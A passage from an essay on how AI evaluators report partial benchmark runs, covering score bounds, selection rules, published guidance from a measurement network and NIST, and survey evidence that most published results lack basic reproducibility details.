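| Estimated full score | 60%, weighted by group; 95% interval 51% to 69% |
| Worst-case bounds | 14% to 94% |
| Task list | A file with all 500 task numbers, showing which were run and each result |

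The task list is the most useful item for other evaluators because it lets them score another model on the same tasks, try different groups or finish the run.

It matters when the evaluator fixed the rule, because the same 100 tasks could be a fair sample or the best of five draws. Without the line on timeouts, a reader can't tell whether "100 tasks run" means 100 started or 100 finished.

A nearly complete run needs much less explanation. For GPT-5, three sentences would cover the missing tasks: "GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 tasks. The other 23 did not run reliably on our systems. The score on all 500 tasks would be between 71.5% and 76.1%." OpenAI published all of this except the bounds, and also named the 23 tasks.

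### Official guidance

Published guidance supports most of this statement but covers missing tasks less thoroughly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, report uncertainty, and document the number of attempts and how they combined them. It also considers preregistration, which means writing down and approving the plan before testing starts, to be best practice. Preregistration would show when the evaluator fixed the selection rule. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

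One of the Network's recommendations creates partial runs. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best from a model, and if they use the same tasks for the reported score, it will be too high. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for these adjustments and the rest for the final score. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks for the final score. If the split is random and the solve rate is 60%, the standard error in estimating the full-benchmark score from these tasks is between 3.3 and 4.4 points. The Network asks evaluators to explain how they divided the tasks, and a stratified random split would be the safest choice.

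In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. In a February report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating performance on the benchmark itself or on similar questions more widely, and to disclose their assumptions. For a partial run, the most important assumption to disclose is how the missing tasks relate to the ones that were run.

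Miller (2024) gives advice on standard errors, groups of related tasks and paired comparisons. He treats the tasks as a random sample, so an evaluator with a non-random subset would also need to report the selection rule and bounds on the score.

### Is this too much to ask?

Current reports contain far less than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the token limit. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. No benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan.

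Some of these details may exist in papers or logs that the project's software did not collect, but a reader who looks up a score will usually not find them. Disagreements between scores are therefore hard to resolve. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organization had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

The main objection to fuller reporting is the work involved, and Reuel and colleagues accept much of this objection. They argue that forms and checklists demand a lot of attention and make teams repeat work they have done for other documents, and that evaluators have not widely adopted them. Their own system instead collects information from existing records and accepts incomplete entries.

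Although the objection is strong against long forms, it is weak against the statement above because evaluation software can fill in most of the entries automatically, including the tasks run, attempts, caps, timeouts and cost. The evaluator has to write only the selection rule, the reason for it and the date. This takes a few minutes, while the run may have cost thousands of dollars. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls standardized documentation "the cheapest lever available" for reducing costs, because other groups can reuse well-documented results.

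Honest reporting can put an evaluator at a disadvantage, because a result of "14% to 94%" looks worse than a rival's plain "70%", even if both come from the same kind of run. Leaderboards could remove this disadvantage by calculating the bounds for every entry, which requires only the number of tasks solved, the number run and the total in the benchmark.
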